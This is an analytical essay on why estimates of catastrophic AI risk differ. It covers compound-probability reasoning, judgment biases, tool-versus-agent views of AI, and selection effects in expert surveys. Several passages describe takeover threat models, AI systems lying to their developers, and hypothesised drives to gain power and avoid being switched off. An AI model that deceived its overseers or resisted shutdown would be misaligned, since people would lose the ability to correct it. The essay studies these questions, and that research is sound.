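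Trump's victory is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem. Events with a 2% chance do happen. Morris (2016) also reports that Silver's team thought little of Trump as a candidate, comparing him to earlier failures such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. A forecaster with that opinion would have reached a low number without breaking the forecast into stages. In his post-mortem, quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver said that 2% had been too low but that 10% or 15%, still long odds, would have been entirely appropriate.

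Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had wanted the answer to be high. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method as a way to think through what a plan requires when there is little else to go on. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Two disputed examples are too few to settle whether the method usually helps or harms.

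A calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose six steps towards catastrophe all depend on whether governments are bad at responding to new dangers, and there is a 50% chance that they are. If they are, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The actual chance that all six happen is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the same answer. If the first step happens, governments are probably bad at responding, so the second has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%.

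How much this matters for AI depends on whether such a common cause exists. Soares thinks that if the first stage or two on a list happen, some force is probably at work that will make the others happen too. Carlsmith agreed in principle and suggested rapid progress in AI and general incompetence as candidates. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful systems arrive, or between either of those and how well society responds. The strongest link he found was that if Yudkowsky is right about one of these things, he might be right about the others too.

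Disjunctive arguments can go wrong in the opposite direction. Six independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each give a total of 47%, and 20 routes give 88%, so a worried person can reach almost any number by thinking of more routes. But the routes may all depend on one condition. Engineered viruses, hacked infrastructure and swarms of drones, for example, are mostly weapons that the same hostile AI could use. If alignment is hard in one world in five, and each route has a 50% chance in that world and no chance in the other four, each still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is then just under 20%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 20%.

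Soares's later writing uses the disjunctive form more. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's six conditions, all of which are necessary for disaster, with a July 2022 post by Soares in which any one of several conditions is enough.

### How people judge compound events

Most people with a p(doom) did not arrive at it by multiplying probabilities. Psychologists have found that when people judge several events together without calculating, they don't adjust enough for how the events combine.

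*On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) reports experiments in which people chose between gambles. In the simple gamble, they won by drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. In the conjunctive gamble, they had to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or 48%, but most people preferred it to the simple gamble at 50%. In the disjunctive gamble, they needed at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of that is 52%, but people preferred the simple gamble.

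*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) explains these choices by anchoring, a tendency to start from a number already in view, here the 90% or the 10%, and adjust too little. People therefore overestimate the chance that a plan with many stages will succeed, and underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail because one of its many parts does.

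Both sides of the AI debate can use this finding. Sceptics can say that a story of AI takeover contains many likely-sounding steps whose probabilities listeners forget to multiply. People who are worried can say that advanced AI is more like the reactor, with many parts that could fail, and that intuition makes it seem safer than it is. However, the bias should also bring the two sides' estimates closer together. If both think each step has a chance of about 50%, and neither calculates, both will give overall estimates too close to 50%. The structure of the argument should therefore separate people most when they do the arithmetic, as Carlsmith did. Bar-Hillel's gambles also differed by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the bias but little about its size.

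The way an event is described also affects how likely people think it is. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions, not to the events themselves. Breaking a possibility into its parts makes people judge it more likely, while breaking up the alternative makes them judge it less likely. In one experiment, people put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58%. Others, who judged the parts separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

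Support theory predicts that someone who has spent years listing ways for AI to kill people will give a higher estimate than the evidence warrants, because they have unpacked catastrophe in detail and left survival as a single vague alternative. It predicts the opposite bias in someone who has unpacked survival by spending years studying the obstacles to a takeover. Splitting catastrophe into alternative routes therefore tends to raise people's estimates, whereas splitting it into necessary stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower them, even when the event is the same.

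### Small risks that repeat

A small yearly risk can become large over many years, just as small risks from separate routes can combine into a large one, because a catastrophe in any one year is enough. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through 75 years is 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%, so the chance of catastrophe is 53%.

If the risk starts at 1% a year but halves every decade as people learn to manage the technology, the total risk over 75 years is only about 18%. Soares expects a dangerous period that ends either when somebody uses an AI system to prevent any other from destroying the world, or when one of the others destroys it, so his estimate does not depend on the risk continuing forever.

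Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the total. A person who considers a yearly risk of 1% and no risk equally likely should put the chance of catastrophe over 75 years at about 26%. Using the average yearly risk of 0.5% would give 31%, which is too high because it treats the years as independent when the same unknown fact about the world affects all of them.

### When each step is uncertain

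Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each step. An essay entered in a contest on AI risk held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, asked what happens if each step has a range of plausible values instead. Its author found ten reviews of Carlsmith's report that offered different probabilities but no substantially different structure. The author then surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts at least to some extent, about a similar chain of steps. The answers implied a risk somewhere between about 10% and 50%, whether people estimated it directly or multiplied their steps. After modelling the uncertainty in each step, however, the author gave a best estimate of 1.6%. (It is a coincidence that six steps at 50% give the same figure.)

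A smaller example makes the reason for the drop easier to see. Suppose catastrophe needs four steps, and the true probability of each is either 10% or 90%. We have no idea which, so there are 16 equally likely combinations.

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The risk ranges over almost four orders of magnitude, though no single step varies by more than a factor of nine. It is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations because one or two low values make the whole product small. The essay's author similarly concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk from AI is below 3%, and that a high average comes from a minority of much more dangerous worlds.

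The example also helps explain why experts' low estimates are so spread out. If 16 experts each believed in a different combination, their answers would look like the right-hand column, even though each expert agreed with many of the others about most of the steps. The small answers in the persuasion tournament also covered many orders of magnitude. People who multiply probabilities would produce that pattern, but so would forecasters who simply choose a tiny number.

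Reducing this spread to a single estimate requires an average, and the choice of average greatly affects the result. The ordinary mean of the 16 risks is 6.25%, about two-thirds of which comes from the most dangerous combination. The essay's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the *n* odds together, taking the *n*th root, and converting the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging in log-odds, and it gives very small values much more influence than the ordinary mean does. For the 16 combinations, it gives 0.9%, about a seventh of the ordinary mean.

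The objection is that anyone who wants to know the chance of catastrophe needs the ordinary mean. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Across 1,000 planets in your position, you should expect catastrophe on five of the 500 safer ones and 250 of the 500 more dangerous ones. That is 25.5% of the total, whereas the geometric mean of odds is only 9%. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions, because it keeps one cautious forecaster from outweighing others who have good reasons for extreme answers. But when one person is considering several possible values of the risk, the rules of probability require weighting each value by how likely it is.

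The essay therefore supports the claim that most plausible worlds are fairly safe better than it supports the claim that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. Even the first claim depends on how independently the steps vary. If one underlying fact makes the probabilities of all four steps in the example high or all of them low, only two of the 16 combinations remain, with risks of 66% and 0.01%. The mean is then about 33%.

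### One question that decides almost everything

That last case suggests a simpler explanation of the gap, in which the number of steps hardly matters because everything turns on one question. Suppose that everybody agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 95% if alignment is hard and 1% if it is easy. For someone whose credence that it is hard is *h*, the overall estimate is

*p* = 0.95*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*)

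Three people with credences of 5%, 50% and 95% in "hard" would put the chance of catastrophe at about 6%, 48% and 90%. They would agree about what follows from each answer, and could agree about nearly everything else in the field, yet a newspaper could describe them as an optimist, an agnostic and a doomer.

A hinge like this produces two clusters only if people are confident about the answer. If their credences that alignment is hard were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their estimates of catastrophe would be spread evenly from 1% to 95%. The hinge would also make those estimates very sensitive to evidence about how hard alignment is. Evidence 19 times more probable if alignment is hard than if it is easy would raise someone's credence that it is hard from 5% to 50%, and their estimate of catastrophe from about 6% to 48%. Evidence about the other steps in Carlsmith's chain would barely matter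 by comparison.

The exchange between Carlsmith and Soares partly fits this view, because one of their two largest disagreements was about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Carlsmith sees the other, about whether people could recover from a serious failure, as a separate question. Soares also said he would be much more hopeful if such systems arrived after 2070, so the time available to prepare also matters to him.

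With these numbers, disagreement about whether alignment is hard cannot explain the lowest estimates. Even a person who is certain that alignment is easy would give 1%, and half of the positive answers in the persuasion tournament were at or below about that level. If the risk in the easy case were zero, a person would still need to put the chance that alignment is hard at about one in 950,000 to reach an estimate of one in a million. That is remarkable confidence about a technical problem that nobody has yet solved. Someone who gives such an answer more likely rejects the question of how hard alignment is, perhaps because they don't expect AI systems to have goals of their own that could conflict with ours.

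## The view that experts have different pictures of what AI is

On this view, experts give very different probabilities of catastrophe because they have different ideas of what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to ask how hard it would be to give it the right goals, because tools don't have goals. But that may be the most important question to someone who thinks of AI as an agent, a system that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective.

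### AI as a tool

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents a moderate version of the tool picture. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" even though they transformed society, and it objects to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked thousands of AI researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, and one replied more bluntly, "Nothing, it's just a software."

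*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks down the arguments LeCun made on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects future systems to have objectives, but thinks engineers can build in guardrails such as "obey humans". He thinks the drive to dominate belongs to social species, and that nobody has much incentive to put it into a machine. He compares AI to the turbojet, which became safer as engineers improved it over decades.

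If AI has no aims that conflict with ours, making it more capable doesn't give it a motive to take over, so the chance of a takeover stays close to zero. People could still misuse it, but causing extinction would take someone malicious or reckless enough to kill everyone and able to defeat defenders with similar technology. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. Someone who accepts all this doesn't need to multiply the probabilities of six uncertain steps, as Carlsmith did. They reject the takeover story as a whole, and much of the probability they still give it comes from the chance that they are wrong about what AI is.

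### AI as an agent

People who hold the agent picture expect advanced AI to develop aims that nobody chose. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks this is already visible. "We're catching our AIs lying," he said in an interview quoted by *Prospect* magazine, adding that neither their instructions nor the intended training told them to lie.

An AI system could be dangerous without hating people. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, systems with very different goals would seek similar means. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. Koçak and colleagues found that the most common pessimistic argument on the podcast, made by 12 speakers, combines this idea with the claim that most possible goals leave no place for humans.

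This picture leads to high estimates because an agent with conflicting aims would search for weaknesses in whatever restrained it. Ordinary engineering hazards, such as wind on a bridge, don't do this. Yampolskiy told Fridman that permanent control would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that can modify itself could also hide parts of its code elsewhere. He thinks humanity would get no second chance, so survival would require the safeguards to work every time.

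The same news can therefore make both sides more confident. LeCun sees a more capable system as a better turbojet, while Yampolskiy sees it as a stronger opponent. But people with either picture reach an extreme estimate only if they are also confident that the picture is right, as with views on how hard alignment is.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

The main evidence that experts' beliefs divide along these lines comes from the 2025 survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which supplied most of the safety researchers. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

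Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. They also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short text. Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The paper mentions p(doom) in its title but reports no probabilities of catastrophe, so it can't directly link either picture to a probability estimate.

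The five statements that matter most here drew these answers before the reading:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
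| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field identified the two worldviews by linking pairs of statements whose answers had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. The first three statements in the table formed a group that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", and the last two formed "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Answers also varied with preferences about when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that surpasses the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. People who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among people who never wanted it built.

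These are groups of statements, and Field did not test whether the respondents fall into two groups. Answers can be strongly correlated without dividing people into two groups, just as height and shoe size are. Answers to the statement about tools had a mean of 3.06 and a standard deviation of 1.07, whereas an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement would have given a standard deviation of 2. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both.

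The table also complicates the idea that the disagreement is about whether AI will have goals. Safety researchers and academics differed least on whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge, and far more on whether people could simply turn the systems off. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people. A group that small, drawn mostly from one fellowship, can't represent safety researchers in general.

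O'Donovan and colleagues offer better evidence of how common the tool picture is. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had posted AI papers online, with a response rate of 7.6%, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked what worried them most about AI, 10.6% of those who answered mentioned malicious use, 9.9% mentioned misuse and 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment would raise the existential risk figure to about 10% at most. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than those who didn't (5% compared with 1%), and named hype less often (2% compared with 10%).

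Asking people what worries them most does not measure how likely they think extinction is, though. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. So the answers are compatible with the 5% medians in the AI Impacts survey.

### Does unfamiliarity make people sceptical?

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results the 21% are those who knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so about 16% must have known a little. Many respondents seem to have accepted the idea without knowing the term, since 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

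The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Among people who knew the concept better, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. If the better-informed group was about 23 people (21% of 111), three of them answering differently would have closed that gap.

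The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. 15% of people familiar with it agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

Concern could also cause familiarity. A person who fears that AI will resist being switched off has a reason to read about why it might, and may choose safety research as a career, while someone who thinks of AI as software has little reason to learn terms for describing its goals.

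The safety researchers alone could have produced most of the correlation. If there were seven of them, they made up about 8% of the sample, and their average answer on whether risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is plausible if most of them knew it well, these two gaps would create a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

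Field's reading exercise is a better test of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned their readings. One group read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, another read a warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a third read a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A control group read a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

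That result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the arguments. It is weak evidence about the effect of long study, since the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What divides the guests on a podcast

A survey can show which beliefs go together, but not which of them start the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues looked for the starting points in 491 episodes of Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two AI models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined the results. In an earlier version of their paper, *Why They Disagree*, they sorted the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The September 2026 version adds a fifth type by separating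 forecasts from current facts, and it replaces "moral" with the broader "evaluative".

On existential risk, the study compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models judged 82% of these 9,182 pairs to be incompatible, and then looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if it didn't depend on any other clash. If the types of premise were equally contentious, each type's share of the roots would roughly match its share of all premises.

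| Type of premise | Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Factual | What is or was the case | 39% | 19% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | What a term means | 5% | 4% |

Causal premises caused the most disagreement overall, and forecasts caused the most relative to how often people used them. Koçak and colleagues summarise the main division as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as something whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute mainly to causal models and forecasts, not values.

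The two sides seem to disagree about how the same future systems would behave. Definitions account for only 4% of the roots, far less than they should if the two sides were simply using words like "intelligence" differently. But the categories are not distinct enough to settle this. For example, the models labelled LeCun's claim about the drive to dominate as factual, although it is central to his picture of what AI is.

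The comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy had three roots:

- whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones
- whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance

The models classified their dispute over guardrails as a consequence of their first dispute. If that is right, LeCun thinks AI is controllable partly because he expects it to arrive slowly, and evidence about the pace of progress could change his picture of AI.

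Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later comparisons that produced the shares in the table. Fridman's guests are also not a representative sample of experts. Four of them based their pessimism on a *Terminator*- or *Frankenstein*-style robot uprising, an argument most safety researchers do not make.

### Positions that fit neither picture

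Some researchers see AI as a tool now but expect it to become an agent later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes scientific discoveries. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviewees were not a random sample, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Even so, their answers show that two people can disagree about whether AI is a tool because they are thinking of different dates.

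Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) depart from both pictures in another way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written in November to launch a research organisation called STABL, they classify views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. One quadrant contains people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

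Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously. In medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials would still take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which would surprise someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software. But when they tested this, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by AI agents. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

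Kapoor and colleagues separate capability from power, which the most hopeful and the most frightened forecasts both tend to link. A person could accept that very capable systems are coming soon but still give a low probability to the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, in which AI does enormous damage and people fail to contain it. Kapoor and colleagues offer no estimate of their own. They regard alignment as only one defence among many and want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central. On their view, the risk depends heavily on what institutions do, so it may be neither negligible nor close to certain.

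Someone who holds the agent picture would reply that these bottlenecks mostly restrain people who follow rules. A drug company has to wait for regulatory approval, but an AI system trying to seize power would not apply for permission. Some obstacles would remain, such as the time it takes to build factories or the need for human workers. People could disagree about how much those would slow a hostile system, even if they agreed that it had goals of its own.

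## The view that people sort into communities

Experts may also disagree because they belong to communities with different prevailing answers. People who already think the danger is high may choose to work on AI safety, and people who join a community may move towards its prevailing number. Sceptics may also decline to give numbers, which would leave worried people overrepresented in any list or survey.

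Each process would produce a different pattern. If people choose their field because of their estimates, newcomers should arrive with high numbers and keep them. If members move towards the group's prevailing estimate, newcomers' estimates should change after they join, falling if they started above it. Suppose the group's median is 25% and newcomers average it equally with their own estimate in log-odds. Someone at 1% would rise to about 5% and someone at 70% would fall to about 47%, so opinions within the group would become less varied. If sceptics are declining to answer, estimates should fall when researchers persuade more of them to take part.

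### Selection without any change of mind

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, one researcher in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, while the median was 5%. If a new field recruited only from that tenth, its median would be at least 25%. That is at least five times the survey median, even though nobody would have changed their mind.

A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared citing such a group to citing philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence that most philosophers are theists. The comparison is a fair warning about sampling, but it doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since people also learn by working on a subject.

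The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk. The Centre is part of a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people allowed them to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers.

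The questions differed, however. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, by 2100, while AI Impacts' simplest extinction question covered only AI and had no deadline. Attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

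Even with these differences, we can check whether selection alone could produce numbers like the summit's. The answers to AI Impacts' extinction question roughly fit a bell curve in log-odds, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.3 natural-log units. With a sharp cut-off, only the most worried 42% of that population would join. Under gradual selection, anyone could join, but each tenfold increase in the odds a person gives catastrophe would multiply their chance of joining by about 2.2. We chose both settings to give a median of 25%, so only the other rows test the fit.

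| | Sharp cut-off | Gradual selection | Summit attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 75th percentile | 48% | 61% | 50% |
| Mean | 34% | 35% | 34% |

The sharp cut-off comes very close to matching the attendees' answers, and it is not especially strict, since two researchers in five would qualify. Gradual selection gets the mean nearly right but spreads the answers too widely. If real selection is gradual, something else must have brought the attendees' answers closer together. They may have influenced one another, or the organisers may have invited people who already agreed. One critic of the survey said the organisers chose people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas and then circulated memos by its central figures. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, which in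 any case were mostly about priorities.

### The pull of a community's number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the strongest case that communities inflate estimates. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Someone who believes a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. Within AI safety, they think, the echo chamber "can be deafening", and people state a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. They suspect that forecasters lean the same way, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. People keep the opinions they came in with because there is little evidence about extinction to correct them.

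Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictive policies. That may be a good rule for governments, but an explanation of why experts disagree has to cover biases in both directions.

People can also come to judge their own estimates against their community's. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The label makes sense in comparison with people who say 50%, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve it for a figure about a thousand times lower.

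Anchoring may have affected the persuasion tournament too. Its participants received a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median was 3%, fairly close to that, but the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups had the same list, so anchoring could explain the gap only if the superforecasters resisted it better, perhaps because they noticed that most of the forecasts came from one community.

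Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's medians will serve as anchors. The organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts because nobody can score a forecast of extinction. In a future tournament with the same rule, a participant could do well by adjusting the published median slightly. Estimates would then converge without new evidence.

Moving towards other people's estimates is often reasonable. Hinton did so when he lowered his from above 50% to 10–20%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whether peers changed their minds was an informative crux (a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate). But people can easily count one opinion several times. If ten colleagues all took their figure from the same respected researcher, their estimates together provide little more evidence than that researcher's alone.

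Newcomers also hear a lopsided set of arguments. Someone who puts the risk at 50% may spend a career arguing that the danger is real, while someone who puts it at one in a million has little reason to spend years refining a rebuttal. A person who fairly weighed everything in print could therefore move towards the safety community's estimate without wanting to fit in.

### Differences between employers

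In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. He also asked how likely such an outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer to that question was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

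Answers to the second question differed greatly by employer. The five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, and those at OpenAI averaged about 21%. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would still have been about 35%, so they did not account for most of the concern. With so few people, and no record of what they thought before they were hired, the survey can't show whether MIRI attracted pessimists or made its employees pessimistic.

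Bensinger pointed out that he might have influenced the answers. He had recently defended high estimates in an online discussion, which could have anchored respondents who were following it. Others knew he was worried and may have wanted to give an answer he would approve of.

The survey also showed that Bensinger had misjudged his colleagues. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to his first question. Among the respondents who best matched that description, 11 of 19 (58%) did. Strong proponents of AI risk in the persuasion tournament similarly overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who spends most of the day with worried colleagues could easily overestimate how common that worry is.

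Social pressure can also push estimates down. One researcher recalled feeling odd about answering 65% in a 2020 survey when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, but gave that answer anyway. They had also noticed that their estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive became more cautious when they talked to people who might find bold ones off-putting.

If communities strongly pulled their members towards one number, we would expect those members to agree more than they do. Carlsmith and Soares knew each other's arguments in detail and still gave 5% and 69%. The answers at the 2026 summit ranged from 5% to 95%.

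### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A survey taken at one time can't distinguish people who were worried before they joined a community from people who became worried afterward. Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the same people twice for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, though only over one evening. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous poll both before and after the event.

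The poll adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to their midpoints. The audience averaged 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% after it. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on the original question in 2023, 34 percentage points below the audience's average before the talk. The different wording and the passage of time probably explain some of that gap, but the talk raised the average by only six points, so most of the concern was already present in the people who chose to attend.

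The people who changed their minds were mostly those who knew least about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity had made no significant difference to people's estimates beforehand. Newcomers may have moved furthest because they were adopting the view of a community they had just met, or because the arguments were good and new to them. They were probably not copying the rest of the audience, since they started near its average and moved above it, towards the speaker's more pessimistic view.

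Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, but ten people are too few to show that experts found the case unconvincing. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and Kestin and Soares did not check whether the changes lasted.

### People who decline to give a number

Some sceptics object to the questions themselves. One expert invited to take part in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey about when machines would match human abilities, wrote that they "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and none of them expected such machines later than the average for their group. These replies gave no sign that the survey had missed sceptics,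 but the most determined sceptics were probably among the 25 who still hadn't answered.

AI Impacts faced the same objection. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in its 2023 survey and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked people to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do work for strangers who email her.

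In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace responds to the charge that the survey is biased. She accepts that a few people refuse because of their opinions, and that safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, but she doesn't think either group is large enough to produce the 5% median. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, having seen at most three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. When Grace tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including MIRI's, the response rate hardly changed. One known bias would lower the survey's estimates, because people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates but were less likely to respond.

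Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so fear of AI was probably not why they took the survey. Their median answer on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which she treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community.

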